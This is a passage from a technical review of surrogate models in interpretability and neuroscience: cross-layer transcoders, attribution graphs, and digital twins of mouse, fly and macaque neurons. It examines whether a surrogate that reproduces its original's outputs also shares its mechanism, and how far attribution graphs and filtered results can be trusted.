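Other groups have rebuilt the method and reproduced many of its qualitative findings. In a joint post by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a graph of Gemma 2 2B that goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, with shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin. In Llama 3.2 1B, changing features that track where a clause ends altered how the model continued an ambiguous sentence. These results show that the method finds sensible features in other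 models, but they don't measure how closely effects in the surrogate match those in the original. No outside group seems to have published a repeat of the layer-by-layer comparison.

The post also reports an attempt to improve per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 by training them on the original model's output probabilities. The outputs improved, with KL divergence falling from 0.33 to 0.20, but the explanations became slightly less complete. The replacement score, which is the share of a graph's influence that comes from input tokens instead of error nodes, fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

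Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used a task that researchers had already partly reverse-engineered. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small has to complete the second year so that it is later than the first. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote those after it. Goodfire's cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also contained features that promote large numbers, but one of the most influential did so almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year ended in 90. Others were active only for a narrow range of starting years.

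These descriptions come from multiplying the features' decoder vectors by the vectors for the output tokens, which requires no change to GPT-2. The features may differ from the neurons because of an error in the CLT or because the CLT divides up the same computation in another valid way. Suppressing the features in both the CLT and GPT-2 and comparing how the probabilities of all the years shift would help distinguish these explanations.

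In *Planning or Improvisation* (2026), the size of an intervention's effect varied with the surrogate and not with the language model. The paper uses open models and several publicly available CLTs to repeat an experiment from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which changing features for a planned rhyme made Claude 3.5 Haiku end a line of verse with a different word. With one family of CLTs, the intervention made the new word $10^5$ to $10^7$ times as likely and raised its probability to between 0.48 and 0.85. With another family, the word became at most 157 times as likely and its probability never exceeded 0.000005.

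A failed intervention may therefore be better evidence about the CLT than about whether the model plans its rhymes. The ratios are also misleading on their own, since a 157-fold increase still left the new word with a probability below one in 200,000. *Planning or Improvisation* recommends reporting the probability before and after the change, along with what the model writes.

A comparison between surrogate and original is also only meaningful if both receive the same type of ablation. A tester can set a component to zero, to its average, or to its value on another prompt. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways such experiments vary, and finds that, when tested more precisely, two well-known circuits are much less faithful than reported.

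*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a check that uses the surrogate's own errors as perturbations. The usual tests replace MLPs with transcoders, either one at a time or all at once. The check adds a third test, which replaces all the MLPs but gives each transcoder the original model's clean activations. If every transcoder reproduced its MLP's computation exactly, all three tests would give similar results. This check doesn't require designing a perturbation, but it covers only the shifts that the transcoders happen to cause. A gap between the results also doesn't identify which transcoder is at fault.

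### Why a neuron twin has no cell to silence

Neuroscientists can silence cells in a living animal, but a typical digital twin has no equivalent intervention. In Wang and colleagues' twin, each neuron's predicted response comes from a shared core through that neuron's own readout. Deleting neuron 12's readout therefore leaves the predictions for all other neurons unchanged, whereas silencing neuron 12 in the mouse would affect the cells that receive its signals. The units inside the core do influence one another, but training never matched any of them to a particular cell.

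Some twins, such as OmniMouse, also take the activity of other neurons as an input. Setting one of these inputs to zero still isn't the same as silencing the neuron. Suppose two neurons are active only when a third excites them both. When the first is quiet, the second usually is too, so the twin learns to predict the second neuron's silence from the first's. If an experimenter silences the first neuron, the second still responds to the third, and the twin's prediction is wrong. A twin can't learn the difference between a quiet neuron and a silenced one from ordinary recordings, however many it is trained on.

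### Knockout training in flies

One solution is to silence real neurons and include the results in the surrogate's training data. Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*, did this with male fruit flies courting a female. Visual projection neurons, which come in many types, carry signals from the fly's eyes to the central brain. The researchers genetically blocked the output of one of 23 types in each group of males and recorded how the males moved and sang.

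Their network takes in the last 10 frames of what the male saw, about 300 milliseconds, and predicts his movements and song. In between, all the information passes through a layer of 23 units, one for each silenced type. During training on flies with type $k$ silenced, the program sets unit $k$ to zero. If $D_k$ is the data from those flies and $D_0$ the data from flies with nothing silenced, training minimises

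$$\sum_{k=0}^{23}\;\sum_{(x,\,y)\,\in\,D_k} \text{loss}\big(y,\; s(x \text{ with unit } k \text{ set to } 0)\big),$$

with no unit changed for $k = 0$. Cowley and colleagues call this knockout training. At the start, the pairing of units with cell types is arbitrary. It acquires meaning because each unit's absence has to change the predicted behaviour in the way that silencing the real cells changed the fly's. In simulations, the method recovered the role of each type whose silencing altered behaviour. A type that makes no difference when silenced alone gives the training nothing to work with.

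The network predicted behaviour in held-out frames, and the average changes in behaviour it predicted correlated significantly with the real changes across the 23 silenced types. But the network was trained on data from all 23 silencings, so these scores don't measure how well it would predict the effects of a new one.

Recordings from five of the cell types provided a more independent test, because the network had learned only from behaviour. After correction for noise, each unit's activity explained on average about 35% of the variance in its cell type's responses to a simulated female. This was significantly better than in networks trained without matched silencing, including one trained with units silenced at random. When Cowley and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of all 23 units to each cell type, the variance explained on held-out data rose to about 65%. The network therefore contains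 much of the information needed to predict the responses, but not always in the unit matched to that cell type. For their later analyses, they chose the best of ten trained networks partly by its match to these recordings, so the recordings are no longer a held-out test of that network.

The natural held-out test is to silence several cell types together. There are 253 possible pairs alone, and the training included none of them. Holding out one of the 23 single silencings wouldn't work, because without that data nothing would tie the cell type to its unit in the network. Cowley and colleagues suggest combinations as a further test. This test matters for their main conclusion, that many types jointly guide courtship, because they silenced combinations in the network that they had not silenced in flies. The network can't learn from single silencings that either of two types is enough to keep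 a male chasing.

*Visual recognition of the anteroposterior female body axis drives spatial elements* reports separate experiments in which male courtship depended on several independent populations of these neurons. This makes it more plausible that many types contribute, but it doesn't test the network's prediction for a particular combination.

Knockout training would be far easier with a language model, since a program can alter the original millions of times and record every result. Ameisen and colleagues are optimistic about training surrogates directly for mechanistic faithfulness. Testing such a surrogate would require holding out whole kinds of intervention, for example by training it on changes to single features and testing it on changes to several at once.

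## Checking whether equal outputs come from the same mechanism

A surrogate that agrees perfectly with its original on held-out inputs may still compute its outputs in a different way. For example, someone can multiply 12 by 15 by adding up fifteen twelves or by using long multiplication. Both methods give the same answer for every pair of whole numbers, so you can't tell from the answers which one the person used. Philosophers call it underdetermination when the evidence fits several explanations equally well.

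Researchers study this problem in two ways. They can build an original whose mechanism they know and check whether the surrogate recovers it, or they can train several surrogates on the same original and compare their mechanisms. If two surrogates predict equally well but work differently inside, at least one has the wrong mechanism.

### A two-step calculation that became a lookup table

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses an original small enough to write out in full. Its four inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are each 1 or −1, and it determines whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer has four neurons:

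$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −1, then $e$ is 1. If the signs are the other way round, $f$ is 1, and if $a$ equals $b$, both are 0. The sum $e+f$ is therefore 1 exactly when the first pair differs, and $g+h$ does the same for the second pair. The second layer has a single neuron,

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

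which is 1 only when both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Its first-layer features wrote the second layer's output themselves, through their extra decoders. Four of them each recognised one of the four inputs for which the answer is 1. A feature of this kind is easy to construct. For example,

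$$\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$$

is 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other fifteen. The original calculates the answer in two steps, and the CLT looks it up in one. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed everything perfectly, but they kept the second step, with second-layer features that read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

The CLT is right on all 16 inputs, so no held-out test on them could show that its mechanism differs from the original's, but an intervention can. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), $e$, $g$ and $i$ are all 1. If a tester sets $e$ to 0 after the first layer, the original's $i$ falls to $\text{ReLU}(0+1-1) = 0$. The CLT's $i$ stays at 1 because a first-layer feature writes it directly.

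Unfamiliar kinds of input can also distinguish the surrogate from the original. If $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the original gives $e = 2$ and $i = 1$. All four lookup features of the form above give 0, so a surrogate built from them would output 0.

### Why the sparsity penalty rewards the shortcut

The CLT's sparsity penalty for a feature is $\tanh(c\,\lVert W \rVert\, a)$, where $a$ is now the feature's activation, $c$ is a constant, and $\lVert W \rVert$ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the surrogate has to write a 1 in three places: $e$, $g$ and $i$. If every feature has an activation of 1, it has these options, among others:

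| How the surrogate writes $e$, $g$ and $i$ | Active features | Total decoder length |
|---|---|---|
| A separate feature for each, as in the original | 3 | $1+1+1 = 3$ |
| A first-layer feature for $e$ and $g$, a second-layer feature for $i$ | 2 | $\sqrt2+1 \approx 2.41$ |
| One first-layer feature for all three | 1 | $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$ |

The last option has the lowest penalty. For weak activations, the penalty grows with the total decoder length, and for strong ones it is roughly proportional to the number of active features. If the first feature also writes $i$, its decoder lengthens from 1.41 to 1.73, whereas a new feature for $i$ adds a length of 1. A feature that writes equally strongly to 16 layers has a decoder only four times as long as one that writes to a single layer. Training therefore favours a CLT that skips steps over one that reconstructs equally well without skipping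 them.

The number of available features limits this shortcut. With ten pairs instead of two, the original would need 21 neurons, but a lookup table would need 1,024 entries for the final answer alone. The toy model is an easy case for the shortcut because it is so small, but real CLTs have millions of features, which is enough for many lookup tables.

### Signs of skipped steps in language models

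Experiments on GPT-2 small fit this account. In a CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had about the same number in every layer. The CLT's early features may perform computations that the model performs in later layers, but the same pattern would appear if the model's later layers mostly repeated what earlier ones had computed.

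The same two readings apply to the seven-step chain of Copenhagen features that Ameisen and colleagues collapsed with their CLT. If seven MLPs each read the word's own vector and add to the same signal, the merged version is accurate and simpler. If each MLP needs the previous one's contribution, the CLT has removed real steps. A tester could check by blocking one MLP's contribution from reaching the next MLP in the original model. The later contributions would weaken only if they depend on the earlier ones.

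In Gemma 2 2B, per-layer transcoders and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) suggested different explanations for the same prediction, the word "sell" in the MIT software licence's phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The per-layer graph combined features for words about selling with features for lists of present-tense verbs in general. The CLT graph had no counterpart to the verb-list features, and its main features connected mostly to the first two layers, as if the model had memorised the phrase.

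To check whether the verb-list features were general, the researchers had a language model write 20 new prompts containing verb lists, and compared them with 20 control prompts. The features were active on 11 of the verb-list prompts and none of the controls. Suppressing the features changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence.

This suggests that the CLT missed something the model represents. The intervention is weaker evidence that the model uses it the way the graph shows. The features are in late layers and directly promote present-tense verbs, so subtracting them would make "sell" less likely regardless of what had activated them. The CLT and the transcoders also came from different developers, so differences in training may explain part of the disagreement.

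### A memory that the original never had

Ordinary transcoders can also learn a mechanism that the original layer doesn't use. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) starts with a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in its input. The layer needs two neurons per number, since $|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned these neurons.

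Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, recur in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that adds

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output. This feature recognises $p$ and writes out the answer for it, although the original treats $p$ like any other input. Sparsity is again the reason: the original's method needs three active features on $p$, and the memorised answer needs one. Such features formed when the repetition and the sparsity penalty were both strong enough. Web text contains many repeated passages, so a transcoder might memorise a passage that its language model did not.

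A small change to the input reveals the extra feature. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, this feature alone produces the right output on $p$. If the first number in the input rises from 1 to 1.1, the original raises only its first output to 1.1, but the transcoder raises all three.

Olah also gives a reason to expect such differences to be limited. A transcoder has to match the original after every layer, and two sorting algorithms that had to match in memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. But the Boolean CLT matched the original's state after both layers and still used a different mechanism, in which the second state didn't depend on the first.

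### Known networks in place of a brain

Neuroscientists sometimes use prediction scores to infer features of the brain's architecture. If a recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself, predicts neural responses better than a purely feedforward one, they may take this as evidence that the brain relies on recurrence. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) tested this reasoning by replacing the brain with networks of known architecture.

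The study used six image classifiers: three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), the recurrent CORnet-S, a transformer and an MLP-Mixer. Each stood in for the brain in turn, and all six were candidate models for predicting its responses. The candidate with the right architecture had different random starting weights from the original, except in the Mixer's case, where it was an exact copy. This is a much easier task than studying a brain, because the originals have no noise and the right architecture is always among the candidates.

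For their first score, they used linear regression to predict 3,000 units in a layer of the original network from each candidate's activations, then took the median correlation on held-out images. The right architecture usually scored highest, but a wrong one scored higher on several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. On some layers of ResNet18, CORnet-S scored highest, so a researcher relying on this score would have inferred recurrent connections in a network that has none.

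Their second score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares which pairs of images produce similar activations in the two networks. It always ranked the right architecture first, although some wrong ones came close. The margin grew when they used every unit instead of a sample, which suggests that recording more neurons would help. Both scores separated the candidates better on photographs and rendered objects than on textures and noise. This may be partly because the texture set had only 135 images, while each of the others had at least 3,000.

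Han and colleagues then tested whether the scores could distinguish convolutional networks from transformers. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three originals, excluding each original's own architecture. CKA showed no significant difference between the two classes on 15 of the originals' layers, and regression showed none on 10. Scores also varied widely within each class, so a researcher who compared only one network from each class with an original could conclude that either class was the better match.

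A slightly higher score is therefore weak evidence about architecture. The candidates here had learned to classify images, and only the linear weights were fitted to the original. A twin like the one Wang and colleagues built also trains its core on recorded neurons, and this extra freedom might make architectures even harder to tell apart.

Han and colleagues recommend checking architecture separately, with anatomical methods or with stimuli designed to distinguish the candidates. For example, a network with only local connections can't combine distant parts of an image in its first layers. If neurons at an early stage respond to a combination of two widely separated shapes, that is evidence against such a network, however well it predicts responses to photographs.

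### Eight twins of the same mice

*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (Lima, Beyeler and colleagues, 2026) compared eight surrogates of a real visual system, trained on recordings from the primary visual cortex of three freely moving mice. The surrogates had the same recurrent part and training loss, and differed only in the encoder, the network that processes each video frame.

They then froze the twins and trained probes on their internal activations. A probe is a linear classifier whose accuracy shows how easily one can read certain information from the activations. One probe had to identify which of eight orientations a striped pattern had, and another had to detect a faint target. The table compares two twins, one with an encoder that Xu and colleagues designed in 2023 and one with SqueezeNet, a small image classifier.

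| | Xu and colleagues' encoder | SqueezeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the recorded responses | 0.527 | 0.533 |
| Orientation probe (chance is 0.125) | 0.776 | 0.614 |
| Contrast probe (chance is 0.5) | 0.908 | 0.906 |

The twins predict neurons about equally well, but orientation is much easier to read from the first than from the second, SqueezeNet. On a third probe, for the direction of moving dots, SqueezeNet scored 0.562 while most of the other models stayed close to the chance level of 0.5, so it isn't simply a worse model of vision.

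The orientation gap is somewhat uncertain, since Lima and colleagues trained each twin only three times and SqueezeNet's orientation accuracy had a spread of 0.091 around its average. A probe can also detect information that the twin doesn't use to predict neurons' responses. These scores don't show which twin is more like the mouse. One could compare the twins with the mice by training the same probe on the mice's recorded responses to the same stripes, but the probe would still have a different number of units to read from in a twin than in a mouse.

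Across all eight twins, those that predicted better tended to have higher probe accuracy. The correlation was 0.88 for contrast, 0.79 for orientation and 0.69 for motion, though the motion correlation was not statistically significant. Activity in the better predictors also spanned more dimensions, closer to earlier measurements of mouse visual cortex. Prediction scores therefore seem to carry some information about what a twin represents, but it is hard to judge how much from eight models. The 95% confidence interval for the orientation correlation runs from about 0.19 to 0.96.

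### Whether the mechanism has to match

A researcher may use a surrogate only to generate hypotheses. Lindsey and colleagues do this with attribution graphs, then test the hypotheses by perturbing Claude. If the surrogate has the wrong mechanism, the experiment on the original should show it, and the researcher has lost some time. Testing on the original works well for language models, less well for mice, and not at all for new claims about the MICrONS mouse.

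It also misses hypotheses that don't arise from the surrogate. A CLT that skips steps produces graphs without those steps, so nobody thinks to test them. A researcher with only the CLT's graph of the licence would have had no verb-list feature to suppress.

Many claims don't depend on the mechanism. Ding and colleagues used a twin to estimate which neurons respond alike, which requires accurate predicted responses but not the same internal steps. For someone who only wants to know what the original will output, a wrong mechanism arguably matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. But the mechanism itself matters to someone who wants to know whether a language model worked out an answer or recalled it. It also determines what happens when someone changes an intermediate step, as with $e$ in the Boolean network.

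### Remedies and their results so far

In Olah's toy model, Jacobian matching, which penalises differences between the surrogate's slopes and the original's, removed the memorised feature, although the features for the three numbers in $p$ were still slightly wrong. The memorised feature has no output error on $p$, but its Jacobian there is wrong in six places because each of the three outputs responds to two inputs that it should ignore. Jacobian matching should also detect the Boolean shortcut if one takes the slope with respect to the second layer's own input. In the original, a small rise in $e$ raises $i$ by the same amount, but the CLT's second layer doesn't respond.

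Olah presents these results as preliminary and describes two problems. A transcoder can game the penalty with features that have large weights and a strongly negative bias. These features are barely active, so they add little to the loss, but their large weights still change the Jacobian. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable. If a language model spreads each concept over neurons that it also uses for other concepts, its Jacobian includes interference between the concepts, which a readable surrogate should leave out.

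Another remedy is to change the sparsity penalty so that it adds up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors layer by layer. The one-feature shortcut in the table would then have a total length of 2.41, the same as the two-feature option. But the penalty would still pass this total through tanh, which levels off, so a strongly active feature could write to more layers with almost no increase in the penalty. This may be why, in an informal trial on Qwen 3 models, the change made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers.

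Developers could also let each feature write only to, say, five layers. In an 80-layer model, this would reduce the number of layer-to-layer decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, so training would take much less compute. The limit would prevent shortcuts across many layers but still allow a shortcut across two, like the one in the Boolean model.

Training for causal abstraction targets the mechanism more directly, by making the surrogate match the original under interventions. For example, if one runs the Boolean network on (1, −1, 1, −1) but gives $e$ and $f$ the values they have on (1, 1, 1, −1), its output changes from 1 to 0. The lookup CLT still outputs 1 after the same change, so the training loss would penalise it. Ameisen and colleagues note that earlier methods in this family typically need a specified task or other supervision, whereas a CLT learns without either.

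Cowley and colleagues used a related method, knockout training, which improved the match to real fly neurons. It involved only 23 units, each paired in advance with a cell type that the researchers could silence. To use it on a CLT with millions of features, someone would first have to decide which change in the original network corresponds to each feature.

A surrogate might also learn to match the network's behaviour under the interventions without recovering its mechanism. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) studies a similar problem with circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that researchers keep while replacing the signals from all the others. A circuit's faithfulness score measures how well it matches the intact network's outputs under these replacements. In some pairs of circuits of the same size, the one with the higher score was worse at reproducing the network's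 behaviour on held-out inputs. A circuit can score highly because it works well with the replacement signals, which the network doesn't receive in normal use.

Using the original's own neurons as the units of the graph avoids some of these problems, since those neurons can't represent a memory that the original lacks. Shabalin and Piotrowski built such graphs and found interpretable features in them, for example for distress in Gemma 3 27B. But the graphs explained less of the output than graphs from the Gemma Scope transcoders with the same number of active units.

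When a transcoder feature closely matches a single neuron, researchers can check it by silencing that neuron in the original model. Such features made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for all but one of the transcoders tested, but no more than 33% in early layers. Researchers can mark these nodes in a graph to show which neuron to silence for each one.

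## Deciding which inputs and neurons to trust

A surrogate with a good average score can still be badly wrong about a particular prompt or neuron. Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the letters and capitals of a request for a macro that searches for passwords, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. In the attribution graph, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace what had activated the refusal features. That failure is easy to see, but most graphs contain a mixture of features and error nodes, so a researcher needs a way to measure how much of a given graph is error.

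### Scoring one attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores. Both start from the influence calculation described earlier, with the edges into each node scaled to add up to 1.

The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at input tokens instead of error nodes:

$$R = \frac{I_{\text{tokens}}}{I_{\text{tokens}} + I_{\text{errors}}}$$

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node $v$ that receives input, let $q_v$ be the share of that input that comes directly from error nodes, and let $w_v$ be the node's influence on the output, with a weight of 1 for the output itself. Then

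$$C = \frac{\sum_v w_v\,(1 - q_v)}{\sum_v w_v}.$$

Suppose a graph has four nodes: a token, an error node, a feature and an output. After scaling, the edges are:

| Into | From the token | From the error node | From the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |
| Output | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The token's influence on the output is $0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.6$, and the error node's is $0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.4$. The replacement score is therefore 0.6. For completeness, the output gets 0.8 of its input from sources other than the error node, and the feature gets 0.6, so

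$$C = \frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.6}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.73.$$

Completeness is higher because it counts the full 0.5 that the output receives from the feature, even though 40% of the feature's own input is error.

Ameisen and colleagues publish both scores for a prompt that their 18-layer model completes with the word "telephone". Each surrogate had 10 million features.

| Surrogate | Completeness | Replacement |
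|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two surrogates account for each step about equally well, but per-layer transcoders need more steps. If every node in a chain of $k$ edges gets a share $c$ of its input from the previous node and the rest from error, the replacement score is $c^k$. On a different prompt, the average path from token to output had 2.3 edges with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. With these lengths, the scores would be $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ for the CLT and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ for per-layer transcoders, close to the published values. This rough check suggests that most of the gap in replacement score comes from path length.

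The CLT's higher replacement score is hard to interpret because a CLT can shorten paths either by merging repeated steps or by skipping steps that the original model performs. The CLT that turned the two-step Boolean calculation into a lookup table had no reconstruction error, so its graph would score 1.0 on both measures while showing the wrong mechanism. A graph of all of a model's own MLP neurons also has a replacement score of 1.0, as Shabalin and Piotrowski note, but it has too many active units for anyone to read.

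The scores also don't distinguish positive effects from negative ones. They count a path through a frozen attention head as explained, although the graph doesn't show why the head attended where it did.

Testing the mechanism requires intervening on the original model. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features in the question about Dallas with features for California, and Claude answered Sacramento. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this is stronger evidence than the graph because the features come from the transcoder but the answer comes from Claude. A transcoder that misrepresented Claude would tend to predict effects that do not occur.

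A low score can still be a useful warning. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited the weights of Gemma 2 2B to change single facts, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They kept using a CLT trained on the unedited model. Across 20 edits, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact. Completeness fell by only about 0.06, so someone checking it alone could have missed the problem. Neither score changed much on prompts about other subjects. The replacement score can therefore be used to detect a mismatch that increases reconstruction error, but not a shortcut like the lookup table, which adds no error.

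Scores are comparable only if they cover the same part of the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues prune a graph, they count the removed nodes as error. For one acronym prompt, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports that Neuronpedia, a website for viewing attribution graphs, uses the same two names for scores that count only the features a user has grouped together. A low score there may mean that the user grouped few features.

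### Dropping neurons that the twin predicts poorly

Neuroscientists often analyse only the neurons that their twin predicts well. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) did this in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, which used twins of macaque V1 and V4 to describe in words what each neuron prefers. For each neuron, they ran 1.2 million photographs through the twin and had a language model summarise captions of the 15 with the highest predicted responses. An image generator then made new pictures from the summary, and a program rotated, resized and moved each picture to maximise the twin's predicted response. A description passed if the best picture had a higher predicted response than 95% of the photographs.

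Lad and colleagues kept a neuron only if the twin's predictions correlated above 0.4 with the neuron's average responses to held-out images. This left 438 neurons in V1 (84% of those recorded) and 205 in V4 (52%). In both areas, descriptions passed for 96.1% of the retained neurons, compared with 8 to 9% when they applied the same search to random photographs.

They conclude that concise descriptions capture the selectivity of most neurons in V1 and V4. For V1, this holds even if every dropped neuron would have failed, since 96.1% of the 84% kept is 81% of all recorded neurons. For V4, the same calculation gives 50%, or 98% if every dropped neuron would have passed. The V4 result covers only the more predictable half of the recorded neurons, so whether the conclusion holds for "most" V4 neurons depends on the half that was dropped.

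They applied a second filter before describing what suppresses a neuron, excluding neurons that responded sparsely. This left 166 of the 205 V4 neurons. The descriptions passed for 97.6% of these, or about 41% of all recorded V4 neurons.

A threshold on raw correlation also drops neurons for two different reasons. Consider two neurons, with the noise ceiling from the earlier section:

| | Noise ceiling | CC_norm | Raw correlation | Kept at 0.4? |
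|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy neuron, good model | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.375 | No |
| Reliable neuron, poor model | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.43 | Yes |

The twin captures 56% of the explainable variance in the first neuron and only 20% in the second, yet the threshold keeps the second. Two thresholds would avoid this. One would drop neurons with unreliable responses, which the experimenter can identify from repeated showings without the twin. The other would drop reliable neurons with a low CC_norm. Researchers should report how many neurons fail this second threshold, because those neurons respond consistently to something the twin has not learned.

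### Dropping test prompts

Filters on test prompts have the same effect. Ameisen and colleagues' 50% agreement covers only the tokens that passed their filter, and their average graph scores come from 260 prompts chosen in a similar way. If the token filter kept 30% of all tokens (an invented figure), agreement on all tokens could be anywhere from 15% to 85%.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared replacement scores on 30 prompts, using only rare, non-repeated target tokens that the model predicted correctly. This sensibly avoids trivial predictions, but it probably also removes most cases in which the model copies an earlier word, which are the cases that a graph with frozen attention explains worst. Mao and colleagues instead tested on the kinds of prompt they wanted to explain, which are the right prompts for testing their claim.

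### When a stricter threshold changes the conclusion

Two numbers describe any such filter. Let $g(x_i)$ be 1 if the tester keeps case $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\ell(x_i)$ be the surrogate's error on it. Coverage is the share of cases kept, and the retained error is the average error among them:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g(x_i), \qquad \text{retained error} = \frac{\sum_i g(x_i)\,\ell(x_i)}{\sum_i g(x_i)}$$

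A stricter threshold usually lowers both. Suppose researchers have recorded 100 neurons and want to know whether most prefer curves to straight edges. Neurons that prefer straight edges are easier to predict.

| Twin's correlation with the neuron | Neurons | Twin gets the preference wrong | Neurons that prefer curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | 40 | 2 | 14 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 30 | 6 | 20 |
| Below 0.4 | 30 | 10 | 20 |

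Assume that the twin's mistakes balance within each row, so that the twin and the recordings give the same number of curve-preferring neurons. The result then depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Coverage | Retained error | Share that prefer curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 18% | 54% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 11% | 49% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 5% | 35% |

At the strictest threshold, the twin is most accurate about individual neurons, but the estimate for the whole population is furthest from the truth. Someone who reported only the last row would cite an error rate of 5% and conclude that most neurons prefer straight edges.

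At a threshold of 0.6, 14 of the 100 neurons are known to prefer curves, and 60 are dropped, so their preference is unknown. The true share that prefer curves could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the dropped neurons do, to 74%, if all of them do. The researchers can report their conclusion at several thresholds, with the share of neurons kept at each. If the conclusion changes with the threshold, they can claim it only for the neurons they kept.

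### Disagreement between surrogates

A threshold on neurons uses existing recordings, but the twin's error on a new image is unknown until someone records the response. A user therefore needs warning signs that don't require the original. For a language model, the user can run the original instead, but warning signs can still help pick out prompts from a large collection where the surrogate may be wrong.

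One sign is disagreement between surrogates trained separately on the same original, because at least one of them must then be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence because the twins may share their errors, as ensembles of V4 models largely did on synthetic images. Suppose each twin's error has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors of any two twins have a correlation of 0.75. Their predictions then vary around their common average with a standard deviation of only

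$$0.2 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.75} = 0.1,$$

half the size of the actual errors. A tester can check on held-out inputs whether the error rises with disagreement, and has to repeat the check for each new kind of input.

Comparing transcoders by their reconstructions is better than comparing them by their features. Two training runs often produce different features, so a feature missing from the second run is weak evidence about whether a particular prompt is unusual.

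### Unusual feature activity

A rise in the number of active features in a sparse surrogate can also be a warning sign. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small language model on simple stories without typos, then trained sparse autoencoders on its activations. When they put a typo in every word, the number of features active in layer 6 rose by nearly 30%. In Llama 3.1 8B, typos in 5% of the words in exam questions lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0% and also increased the number of active features.

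They combine this signal with the reconstruction error in an energy score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $\hat x$ is the reconstruction, $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the training set, $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which that feature is active. With natural logarithms, the weight is 2.2 for a feature active on one example in ten and 6.9 for a feature active on one in a thousand. An input with median error and two common features, each with activation 1, scores $1 + 2.2 + 2.2 = 5.4$. If the error doubles and a rare feature replaces one of the common ones, the score rises to $2 + 2.2 + 6.9 = 11.1$.

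A high score may mean that the surrogate describes the model badly, or that it accurately describes a model that itself handles the input badly. The fall in Llama's accuracy shows that typos affect the original model too. Strong activation of familiar features can also raise the score, because the second term grows with $z_i$. A transcoder's reconstruction error on a prompt is a more direct measure of whether to trust it on that prompt. Surrogates that always keep a fixed number of features active can't show an increase in that number, so Suresh and colleagues left them out of their experiments.

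### Conformal intervals

Neither sign shows how large the error might be. Conformal prediction, a general statistical method, uses past errors to calculate an interval around a new prediction. Suppose a tester sets aside 99 images that were not used to build the twin, records the neuron's responses to them, and sorts the twin's absolute errors. If the 90th smallest error is 0.4 and the twin predicts 1.3 for a new image, the 90% interval runs from 0.9 to 1.7.

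If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds however the errors are distributed, provided the 100 cases are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. Optimised images, new kinds of stimulus and drift in the recording all break this assumption. Neighbouring video frames or tokens also break it, so the tester should take one case from each clip or document.

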